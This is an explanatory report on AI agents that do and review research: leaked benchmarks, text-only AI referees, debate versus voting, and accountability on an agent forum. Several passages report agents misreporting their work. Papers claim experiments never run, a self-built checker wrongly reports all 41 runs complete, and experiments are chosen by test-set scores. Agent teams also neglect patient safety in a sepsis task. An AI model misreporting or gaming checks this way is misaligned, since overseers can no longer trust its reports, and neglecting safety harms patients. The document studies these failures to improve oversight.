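A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, a score that was not statistically significant, meaning chance alone could fairly easily have produced it.

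Both percentages would fit a test of 48 questions, with 44 and then 31 correct answers. If each question had two possible answers, guessing would average 24 correct and would differ from that average by 7 or more, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%, so the agent was right to withdraw its claim. But it would have been wrong to announce that the method doesn't work, because on these assumptions the method's true accuracy could be anything from about 50% to nearly 80%.

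The agents often missed this distinction. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. Agents also mistook equipment faults for findings, drawing false conclusions from numbers that could all have been correct. At one point they plotted a "collapse" of self-improvement that was just thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when a program sends too many requests.

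The journal flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. Judging by the abstracts, many of those flags were probably fair, but an objection from its referees was weaker evidence than it might seem.

### What a text-only objection is worth

The journal's referees normally read only the text of a paper. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

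Suppose an editor thinks a draft is equally likely to be broken or corrected. Out of 32 such drafts, the referees would object to 11 of the 16 broken ones and 10 of the 16 corrected ones. Since 11 of those 21 objections concern broken drafts, an objection would raise the editor's estimate that a draft is broken from 50% to only about 52%. The lack of an objection would be only slightly more informative, lowering the estimate to about 45%, because five of the 11 drafts that drew no objection would be broken.

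More generally, an objection multiplies the odds that a draft is broken by this ratio:

P(objection | broken) / P(objection | corrected) = (11/16) / (10/16) = 1.1

An editor would need a ratio of 9 to go from even odds to 90% confidence. With only 16 drafts of each kind, the referees' true ratio could be somewhat better or worse than 1.1, but it is very unlikely to be near 9.

The corrected versions described the limitation, and the referees apparently objected to the description. According to Maier, the journal's editor concluded that referees who see only the text can't tell a problem the authors admit from one they hide. This creates a bad incentive, because authors who admit a problem attract about as much criticism as those who hide it.

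All 21 configurations of text-only AI judges that the researchers tried also failed a simpler test, a sanity check that used text with its words in random order. A judge that follows an argument ought to notice the scrambling.

AI reviews can still be useful. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found them better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But an AI reviewer can assess a paper's argument thoroughly and perceptively without noticing that a script overwrote the failures.

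Adding referees would have limited benefit because many of the agents ran on the same model families and shared blind spots. According to *No. 036*, a newsletter issue on AI and scientific practice (Torres, 2026), MoltJournal, another preprint server for agents, tries to reduce this problem by drawing reviewers from different model families where possible.

### Turning criticisms into tests

A guest editor at the Journal of Agent Research turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that came with the studies. The scripts overturned a headline conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor.

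By running the scripts, the editor learned which major criticisms were fatal. Without them, the editor could have known at most that about half were. The referees' labels were still useful, since a major criticism was about two and a half times as likely as a minor one to overturn the conclusion. But an editor who followed up only the major criticisms would have missed 24 fatal problems. The text-only referees therefore seem to have been quite good at raising suspicions but poor at judging which ones were fatal.

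In the causality paper, for example, referees who only read the text can't confirm a suspicion about give-away words, no matter how many of them share it. A script could test it by recalculating the score using only the passages without those words. If accuracy fell from 85% to 52%, the paper's main claim would be in serious doubt.

An agent that misunderstands a study can write a script that wrongly overturns it, so somebody has to check the script. Many good criticisms, such as the objection that a question isn't worth asking, can't be written as scripts. Several of the 276 criticisms may also have been about the same study, so these figures don't show what share of the studies were wrong.

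Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had already found, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, that the most important mistakes can be invisible in a finished paper. They tested two AI scientists, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a puzzle they had invented so that no model could know the answers from its training. A hidden rule determined whether a row of coloured shapes was acceptable. It might, for example, require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

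Both AI scientists favoured experiments that did well on the final test data, even when those experiments had done badly on the data meant for choosing between methods. This is like sitting an exam ten times and reporting only the best mark, so that nobody who sees it can know about the other nine.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model audit the work for such failures. Given only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is close to chance. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives figures of 53.7% and 81.5%, apparently from a later version of the study. Access to the logs and code makes the auditor far more useful, but even at 81.5% accuracy it is wrong in about one case in five, so it shouldn't have the final say.

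More recent agents also write papers that don't match their code and logs. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions the original authors had proposed. An AI judge compared the results with the code and logs, and 114 of the 135 papers failed its integrity check. The paper did not match the code in 90 cases, reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and 68 papers claimed work the agent had not done.

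One agent planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its launch program left out all four at one of the settings. The agent then built a checker from the launch program's list instead of the original plan, so the checker reported that all 41 experiments were complete. Somebody had to compare the plan with what ran to find the gap.

A paper failed the integrity check if it broke even one rule. The newest models did much better than the rest. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, although the judge used the same model and so may have missed some of its mistakes. The poor overall results are still hard to reconcile with the 936-agent study, in which audits reproduced every claim they tested. The ledger may explain part of the difference. Also, the audits checked only whether a number followed from the saved files, and a paper can pass that test even if its code doesn't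 do what the text describes.

Human reviewers also seem to benefit from checks that run a paper's code. *FactReview* (2026) describes a tool that does this to test the paper's claims. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers found an average of 9.4 issues per paper with the tool and 5.6 without it, and they took about a quarter of the time when they used it. Some of the extra issues could be false alarms. Scientists quoted in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) were impressed that AI reviewers had read the papers' code, and one thought a human reviewer would not have opened it.

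*Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) goes further and proposes reversing the usual order of review. Authors would submit their code with a short list of claims. An AI system would run the experiments and match each claim to the evidence, and human reviewers would start from its findings instead of the authors' account. This suits fields where the experiment is a program, but it would help much less with studies of patients or fossils, where rerunning the code can check the analysis but not how researchers collected the data.

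### Were the studies better than human papers?

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the 936-agent study found agents did more rigorous research than humans but introduced far fewer new concepts. Both claims need some qualification.

The evidence on rigour comes from comparing 202 agent studies with similar human preprints from the same months. Two of Google's Gemini models rated the full texts, without the authors' names, on a 10-point scale.

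| Quality | Agents' score minus humans' score |
|---|---|
| Claim calibration (how well claims fit the evidence) | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

A lead of two points out of ten is large, but the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating research. Studies from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly, but not significantly, below the human preprints. Those laboratories belonged to the same community, so membership alone evidently did not make their work more rigorous, and the first laboratory's process is a better explanation for the agents' advantage.

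Another problem is that both judges read only the text, so they could rate how rigorous a study looked but not whether its code worked. An agent that has to link every number to a file will tend to write a careful-looking paper. The high score for claim calibration is especially odd because many abstracts mistook a non-significant result for proof of no effect. Human papers may overclaim even more, but the judges may also have missed the error. Bao and colleagues found that AI judges agreed only weakly with experts about the quality of scientific ideas, which is also a reason to distrust the small gap in novelty.

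A second comparison found a much larger gap. It covered continual learning, the agents' largest line of research, which aims to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers that major machine learning and language conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies, and 76% proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 11%.

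Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test setup the agents had built themselves, and proposed no solution. When agents and humans asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and the agent studies went through no such selection. But selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the conferences accepted a quarter of submissions and no rejected paper introduced anything new, about 22% of all submissions would still have introduced something new, compared with the agents' 20%. In reality, many rejected papers also propose new methods.

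Machine learning arguably has too many new methods and too few careful diagnoses. Conferences reward authors for beating a baseline, so some of the human "fixes" may be small improvements that nobody will use. A community of agents that reliably found out why existing methods fail could be valuable, but it would still need others to fix them.

### Did the agents build on each other's work?

The agents' citation chains, in which one study cites a second and the second cites a third, were no deeper than if the agents had picked earlier studies at random. In a community that builds on its own results, the chains should be deeper than that.

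The experiment's short length probably doesn't explain the result by itself, even though it ran for only twelve weeks and most of the laboratories joined in the last stage, because the test compared the chains with chance. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a shared server will make agents' research cumulative. The earlier experiment by Schmidgall and Moor went better, probably because all its agents were trying to raise the same score. An agent could take a prompting technique from another paper and see at once whether it helped. When hundreds of agents study different questions, each can use less of the others' work.

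In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around whichever approach took an early lead instead of exploring others. Suppose ten agents try ten approaches and one quickly scores 70. If the others drop their own ideas to refine that one, nobody will discover that an approach now scoring 60 could have reached 90.

Something like this may have happened on EinsteinArena, where agents had been making small improvements to Gradient's arrangement of spheres before another agent submitted one with a different geometry. The verifier immediately showed that the new arrangement was better. In a field without a verifier, agents would find it harder to recognize a promising but unpopular idea.

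### Which results apply to Agent4Science?

If the agents on Agent4Science only read papers and reply, the most similar part of the 936-agent study is the text-only refereeing, and its results should apply fairly directly. Those referees were limited mainly by not seeing the code, and giving an agent a skeptical persona would not fix that. A reply labelled "challenges" could then be nearly useless as evidence that a paper is broken, even if the reply included a suspicion worth testing.

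One advantage of threads over the journal's reviews is that another agent can point out when the paper already admits a limitation, and readers can see the exchange. This would help with the mistake the text-only referees kept making, but not with flaws that appear only in the code.

The findings about interpretation and novelty probably apply too, because the work in both communities is mostly AI-written studies of machine learning. An agent that honestly reports a null result may still misread it as proof that an effect doesn't exist, and agents that run on similar models may accept the mistake when they discuss the paper.

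The successes are harder to transfer to Agent4Science. The audits relied on saved outputs and a ledger, and the guest editor's tests needed the data from each study. NeuriCo usually makes a paper's code and results public, so agents could run similar tests if their runtimes let them execute code. Self-correction would also be harder if the agent that wrote a paper stops running once it is finished, because that agent can't withdraw a claim when someone finds a leak.

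The crowding result depends on what the agents see before they act. If they see scores or votes, an early favourite could collect most of the comments regardless of its merits. The lab could test this by hiding scores from half of the agents and comparing how widely the two groups spread their attention.

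## Does argument among AI agents improve their judgement of research?

Most experiments on argument among AI agents use exam questions instead of research papers, because exam questions have known answers that researchers can use to score the agents. The usual procedure is multi-agent debate, in which several model instances answer a question, read each other's answers and revise.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested a typical form of debate among AI agents. Five agents each answer a question alone, then read the others' answers and give an updated one. After two, three or five rounds of updating, the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

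Debate usually beats a single agent, but the gain may not come from the arguing, because debating agents also use more computing and finish with a vote. A fair control uses the same amount of computing to produce independent answers, then puts those to a vote. Three agents that debate for three rounds write nine answers, so the control is a vote among nine answers from agents that never see each other's work. Only a lead over this control suggests that the agents gained something by reading each other's arguments.

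### Why voting helps, and when it fails

Suppose nine agents judge whether a paper's main claim holds, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least five are right is

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.90

Here k runs from 5 to 9, and C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from nine. The vote is right 90% of the time, although no agent has learned anything. But if all nine always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as one agent.

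Real agents probably fall between these extremes. Suppose one paper in five has a flaw that every agent overlooks, and each agent is right about 87.5% of the other papers. Each agent is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875). The vote is almost always right about the other papers but always wrong about those with the overlooked flaw, so it is right just under 80% of the time, even with ninety more agents.

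### Debate against voting

Choi and colleagues compared a single agent, debate and voting on seven tests, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a simple vote on the five opening answers 76.9%. The vote also used less computing than the debate, because the agents only had to give their opening answers. However, its lead came entirely from the arithmetic test, where it scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%.

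*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) made a fairer comparison, with nine answers on each side, using 23 small models that anyone can download. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| School maths problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
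| Commonsense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |

Debate and voting were about equal on three tasks, and voting did better on commonsense questions. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because agents kept rereading each other's answers. In a further test with mixed teams, nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% and then stayed flat through five rounds. If the same holds on a forum, later replies in a thread will seldom add much to the first few.

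Some earlier reports that debate hurts performance may reflect a software problem. In a few of Ferreira and colleagues' debates, the transcript grew so long that the model had no room left to answer, and the scoring program counted the blank as wrong. In one comparison, this accounted for nearly all of debate's 1.8-point deficit.

Debate sometimes scores higher than other methods. In *MADIAVE* (2025), agents running on GPT-4o inferred unstated features of products. With ten model calls for each method, debate scored 87.9%, a vote 86.7% and a single answer 85.7%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also reports a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses that mostly cancel out. On exam questions, then, debate seems to work about as well as a vote, and it usually takes more computation.

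Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Picture an agent's belief as an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. It then sees five answers, including its own, and adds a ball for each. If the other agents have the same beliefs, three of the five answers will be right on average, and the expected share of right balls is (3 + 3) / (5 + 5), which is still 60%. In general,

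E[pₜ | earlier rounds] = pₜ₋₁

where pₜ is the agent's belief in the right answer after round t. A quantity that behaves like this is called a martingale. The agent becomes surer of its answer without becoming more accurate on average.

In the model, agents count answers and ignore the quality of the arguments, an assumption that a supporter of debate would dispute. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the model with a theory by Hu and colleagues, who proved that debate can beat a vote under certain conditions. The main question is whether good arguments persuade agents more often than bad ones do.

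### Do good arguments win?

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested this with five GPT-4o agents, focusing on 1,040 multiple-choice questions that the agents had disagreed on. Each agent answered again in three separate conditions: without seeing any other answers, after seeing the other agents' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

When agents reconsidered alone, they changed 37% of their answers. An agent that changes its mind during a debate might therefore have done so anyway.

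Argument seems to have changed an agent's answer in 487 cases, where the agent kept its answer in the first two conditions and adopted another agent's answer only after reading the reasoning. The agent went from wrong to right in 146 of these cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

After adjusting for how many others already agreed with an agent, Hao and colleagues found that agents switched from a wrong answer to an available right one more often than from a right answer to a wrong one. Reading each other's reasoning made both kinds of switch more common, raising the rate from 33% to 40% for switches to a right answer and from 24% to 32% for switches to a wrong one. Across all 4,900 questions in the study, the group's vote was right 77.35% of the time whether agents read each other's reasoning or reconsidered alone.

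The number of peers who held a view influenced an agent more than their arguments did. Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent ended up right 14% of the time when one peer was right and 89% of the time when three were. A lone skeptic with a correct objection would therefore have a hard time persuading the other agents in a thread if most of them liked the paper.

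Debate with weaker agents can also make stronger ones less accurate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared groups of three agents before and after debate. On academic questions, the score of a group with one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. On commonsense questions, debate lowered the average score of all ten groups. The score of a group with three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model in the study, hardly changed on any task.

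*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports the most extreme case. Ten Ministral agents worked on hard maths problems, and agents with a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' responses. The group scored 20.7%, compared with 48.3% when each agent revised its own work alone. Qwen agents abandoned right answers only 7% of the time and Llama agents 11%, so the high rate was partly specific to Ministral. The software also cut each agent's reasoning to 140 tokens, roughly 100 words, which may have ruined some good arguments. Still, Qwen agents scored higher after reading about unrelated problems (63.2%) than after reading about the problem they had to solve (58.8%).

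An agent's confidence after it changes its mind is a poor guide to whether the change was an improvement. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that switched from a right answer to a wrong one gave the wrong one an average probability of 92%.

Nearly all of these models are small or old by current standards. Researchers have tested debate mainly on weaker models because leading ones already answer most such exam questions correctly, which leaves little room for improvement. Newer agents may be better at resisting bad arguments, but these experiments can't show whether they are.

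People may also benefit more from a debate than agents do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued before a judge, either a human without expertise in the subject or a weaker AI model. Only the human judges corrected their judgments through the debate. A thread on Agent4Science could therefore help a human reader even if the agents in it learn nothing.

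### Do personas add real diversity?

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether giving copies of a model different personas makes up for the copies' shared blind spots. They used 50 unusual personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and for each model picked the team whose personas differed most. These teams generally did worse than agents with no persona, as the last column of the table shows.

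Teams with three nearly identical personas did even worse than diverse teams, losing 4.3 points on school maths problems and 7.3 on commonsense questions compared with ordinary debate. Having any persona seems to have made these small models somewhat less accurate, and varying the personas reduced the loss.

That harm shrank as models became more capable. With the largest model in the study, persona teams beat the vote by 4 points on academic questions and 2 on commonsense questions. A result from one model is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that personas harm the agents on Agent4Science. A "skeptic" persona is also much less distracting than a Zen master persona.

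Personas that suit the task may help a little. Choi and colleagues gave agents roles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer to answer questions on professional medicine. The agents scored up to 84.2% in debate, compared with 82.4% for a vote. On school maths problems, agents with roles such as lawyer and economist scored at most 89.0% in debate, compared with 93.7% for a vote.

Human skeptics often object because they know something other reviewers don't, such as the result of a failed experiment in their own laboratory, and a persona can't give an AI agent that knowledge.

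### Do different models help more?

Models from different companies have at least had different training, but most debate systems don't use this advantage. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, found that 81.5% of systems use copies of one model and 27.8% mix models, with some doing both.

Mixing models helps, but mainly through voting. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared debate within each team with a vote on nine independent answers from the same models. Voting scored 89.4% and debate scored 88.4%. Some weak and middling teams beat their best member by more than 10 points, and voting produced larger gains over the best member than debate did.

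An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues was more favourable to mixed debates. But as *PACE* (2026) points out, that study compared them with single answers instead of a vote, so the gain may have come from having several answers.

Voting has limits too, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Giving weak models the same weight as strong ones also lowered the vote's score.

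*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts of future events. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and ten are worth about 1.3. Ten humans with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 3.6.

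Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. They make fewer mistakes, but a second accurate model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

### The hypothesis hivemind

Exam questions have only one right answer, so they can't show whether different models have different ideas. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used a more open task, in an experiment they call the hypothesis hivemind. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 biology papers. Each model proposed a new hypothesis ten times for each paper.

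A program converted each hypothesis into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. For the materials papers, two hypotheses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72. Two from different companies' models scored 0.64, only slightly lower. Hypotheses about different papers scored 0.39, so the measure did distinguish different ideas.

Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contained, using a measure called the Vendi score:

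V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of hypotheses. Ten identical hypotheses score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9, and one from each of ten models scored 3.6. For biology, the score rose from 2.6 to 3.1, so a scientist who consulted ten models instead of one would gain less than one extra idea in either field.

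The experiment had no human comparison group. The models were told to base a hypothesis on a gap identified in the paper, and many papers include explicit suggestions for what to study next. Ten human scientists given the same instructions might therefore also have proposed similar hypotheses. The results are better evidence that using models from different companies adds little variety than that AI models have less varied ideas than people.

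### AI reviewers beside human ones

At Agents4Science, a Stanford-led conference in October 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 separately scored 253 whole papers from 1 to 6, using the same instructions. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.23. Bianchi and colleagues, who organised the conference, report an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of reviewers, so the models agreed somewhat on which papers were better but not on how good they were.

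Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with an average AI score of at least 4, without seeing the AI reviews. GPT-5's scores differed from the humans' by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73, which is more than half the scale. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only their positive results. Since the experts didn't review the papers that the AI reviewers ranked low, the results don't show how many good papers the AI reviewers missed.

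The AI reviewers found real problems, including contradictions between an abstract and the results and a number in the text that didn't match a table. A separate automated check flagged possibly invented references in more than half of the submissions. Papers whose authors reported almost no human contribution at any stage made up 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. The 14.9% was only about seven papers, so the difference could be due to chance.

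Later work has found even wider disagreement. Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, summarises an October preprint in which four models reviewed 200 papers that *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the papers, and another did so for all of them. The second model's verdicts are useless for choosing between papers, even if its comments are good. The researchers also planted one flaw in each paper, and the models detected between 17% and 60.5% of these flaws. The summary gives no false-alarm rate, so even the highest figure may overstate the model's ability to find flaws.

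AI reviewers seem to be better at judging whether a paper is sound than whether it matters. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), GPT-4o's verdicts on finance papers helped predict which ones leading journals would publish within two years. Its scores for correctness and exposition accounted for this predictive power, while its scores for originality and significance added nothing. Journal decisions are an imperfect measure of quality, but the pattern matches what the Chicago lab saw in NeuriCo's agents, which carry out research well but judge it poorly.

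The evidence is mixed even on soundness. The AI reviewers in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received.

AI reviewers may also share a bias towards AI-written papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that reviewers from several model families preferred such papers, and that human judgements did not match this preference. On Agent4Science, where most papers are AI-written, the bias might inflate the praise for nearly all of them by a similar amount. It would still mislead anyone who compared that praise with reviews of human work.

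### When teammates don't fix the problem

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a practical task in which mutual critique failed. A manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases would cost about $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to decide how much safety to give up.

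The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams running on Claude Mythos Preview than for programs built by a single agent with the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having the manager, the other coders or dedicated reviewers approve each piece of work. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

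The main cause seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent left the overall result to somebody else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice harm or try to fix it. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the single agents' average lead across models fell from 24 points to 4.

The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

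The study measured Claude models' safety choices, not the quality of research, and the size of the problem varied greatly. On another task, building a news recommender, the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points. But threads on Agent4Science have a similar weakness. Twenty agents can each comment on a different part of a paper without any of them running its code, because no agent is responsible for doing so.

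### Did the skeptic improve the conclusion?

Suppose an "academic" agent posts that the causality paper's score of 85% supports its conclusion. A "skeptic" replies, under the label "challenges", that a crude keyword program might score just as well. The academic then agrees and withdraws its support.

The debate may have worked, but the academic might also have changed its mind without the challenge, or it might give in to any confident objection. One thread isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so a test would need many papers, some sound and some with a known flaw. The academic would give a verdict on each paper, then a second verdict after reading the skeptic's challenge. For comparison, a fresh copy of the academic would be given the same first verdicts and reconsider them without seeing the challenge.

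Suppose the academic's first verdict is right for 60 papers out of 100. After reading the challenges, it corrects 20 wrong verdicts and abandons 12 right ones, so it is now right on 68. If the copy that reconsiders alone corrects 15 and abandons 8, it is right on 67. The academic changed 32 verdicts after reading the challenges but got only one more right than the copy did, a difference that could easily be luck.

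The test needs sound papers as well as flawed ones, because an academic that gives in to every challenge would look excellent if tested only on flawed papers. The text-only referees at the agents' own journal had a similar problem, objecting to corrected drafts almost as often as to broken ones. The lab should also compare the debate with a vote among several independent verdicts that cost the same in total to run. For judgements with no known answer, such as whether a paper's question was worth asking, human experts could compare the verdicts without knowing which came after a challenge.

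In a single thread, the best evidence would be a result that neither agent controls, such as the keyword program's score. A high score should change the paper's conclusion even if the academic refused to concede, and a low score would refute the skeptic's objection, however persuasive it had sounded. Either way, the challenge would have been useful because it led to the right test. Experiments with exam questions mostly don't capture this benefit because their agents can only argue about the answer, not check it.

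## How can people keep such a forum useful and accountable?

Three computer scientists commented on Agent4Science in *Nature*'s April 2026 report. Tan found "rich, interesting discourse" there, according to The Slop, and cited the thread on medical misinformation as an example. James Zou, who helped build EinsteinArena, worried about empty talk and, according to Claw Times, suggested leaderboards to separate good discussion from noise. Emilio Ferrara of the University of Southern California called the forum's narrow focus on research "a really cool safeguard". But he feared that agents would choose problems that serve as exercises over problems of practical use, so people would have to steer them.

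The usefulness of Tan's thread depends on what a reader wants from it. Suppose one agent proposes telling a model to refuse doubtful medical questions, and another objects that the model would then withhold good advice too. The objection could give Tan a new idea even if nobody tests it. But a hospital that wanted to use the instruction would need to know whether the objection is true, and more replies from agents can't establish that.

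The narrow focus that Ferrara praised keeps agents away from manifestos and invented religions, but it does little to address Ferrara's concern, because an agent can stay on topic and still pick a pointless question. In the 936-agent community, most studies in the largest line of research diagnosed problems in test setups that the agents had built themselves, which seems similar to doing exercises.

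Agents also tend to repeat ideas. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, cite an earlier study in which about 95% of 4,000 AI-generated research ideas were duplicates. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a comparison of a plain prompt with four more elaborate research systems, all working from the titles and abstracts of the same five papers. A popular question can still be important, but agents that keep returning to the same ideas seem unlikely to find useful problems that people haven't pointed out to them.

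### Testing whether the discussions help

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an evaluation of Agent4Science's discussions. The closest substitute is a test of AgentPanel, a forum where researchers submit questions for agents to discuss and can join in themselves. *AgentPanel* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the forum had 467 agents and 1,508 threads by July 2026.

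In a study of AgentPanel, 20 researchers were asked to submit questions and come back later to read the replies. Thirteen of them (65%) preferred AgentPanel to the AI tools they normally used for finding a broad range of research directions. If each had chosen by tossing a coin, 13 or more would have picked AgentPanel about 13% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of a real preference.

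Cui and colleagues also compared the forum with a conventional multi-agent debate on 100 research topics. When both used the model GLM-5, the forum's ideas averaged 6.86 and the debate's 5.99. The forum's ideas were much more feasible but slightly less original. This is encouraging, but the comparison tested ideas, and the main question for Agent4Science is whether the agents' comments about a paper are correct and worth reading.

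The lab could test this by drawing 40 papers at random from the site, so that nobody picks the most impressive threads. For each paper, a single agent that has not seen the thread would write a review, using the same language model and about as much computing as the whole thread. The lab would then split the threads and reviews into points, rewrite the points in one plain style, remove the agents' names and labels, and shuffle them. Experts would mark each point as right or wrong without knowing where it came from.

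In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the reviewer Viet Nguyen noticed that after trying a few signals from inside a model without success, an agent had concluded that no such signal could work. This kind of objection should count because a reader can confirm it from the paper and it changes what the paper shows.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Threads | Single-agent reviews |
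|---|---|---|
| Points made | 400 | 200 |
| Correct points | 160 | 120 |
| Correct points that the other missed | 70 | 30 |

Someone who had already read the reviews would find 70 new correct points among the 400 in the threads, or about one in six. Whether that is worth the reading time depends on how important those points are, so the experts should also say which ones would change their view of the paper or what they would do next. This would also credit the kind of new angle that Tan values.

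Even 70 extra points wouldn't prove that discussion helped, because a second review by a fresh agent would also find things the first one missed. If the second review added 60 correct points, the threads would have added only ten more than that. The lab should also compare the threads with several independent reviews that cost the same in total.

An expert who spent five minutes on each point would need 50 hours to mark all 600. AI judges could do some of this work, but they probably couldn't replace experts in judging importance. Lee and colleagues found that an AI judge with detailed criteria agreed with experts in all 41 cases on whether a paper had followed its assigned direction, but only about 69% of the time on quality and impact.

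### Rankings

Zou's leaderboards work well on EinsteinArena because a program scores every solution. Agent4Science has no such program, so it would have to rank agents or threads by some other measure, and agents would have a reason to pursue that measure instead of good discussion.

Votes are an obvious way to help readers find good answers. On AgentPanel, answers with at least three upvotes or stars scored higher on all four measures of quality that Cui and colleagues examined. This is some evidence that votes do this, though the voters and the judges may simply have liked the same style. Votes also had little effect on anyone's standing on AgentPanel, and if votes decided who led a ranking, agents would have more reason to trade them.

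Ranking agents by confirmed criticisms would be better, but it is hard to decide how to score them. If the ranking counts successes, an agent that posts 1,000 careless challenges and gets 50 right will rank above one that gets 20 right out of 25. If it uses the success rate, the safest strategy is to point out only typos. Experts could weight each criticism by importance, but that would take up the attention the ranking was supposed to save.

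*Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for research by agents, people and laboratories that may not know each other. Each participant has two long-term scores: reputation, which depends on how often other well-regarded participants choose to work with it, and "intelligence", which depends on how well it performs. One version of the scoring gives less credit to agents whose work drew warnings from an audit. Such a reputation score can be circular, since a group of agents can keep choosing each other, and the paper lists collusion and reputation gaming among its unsolved problems.

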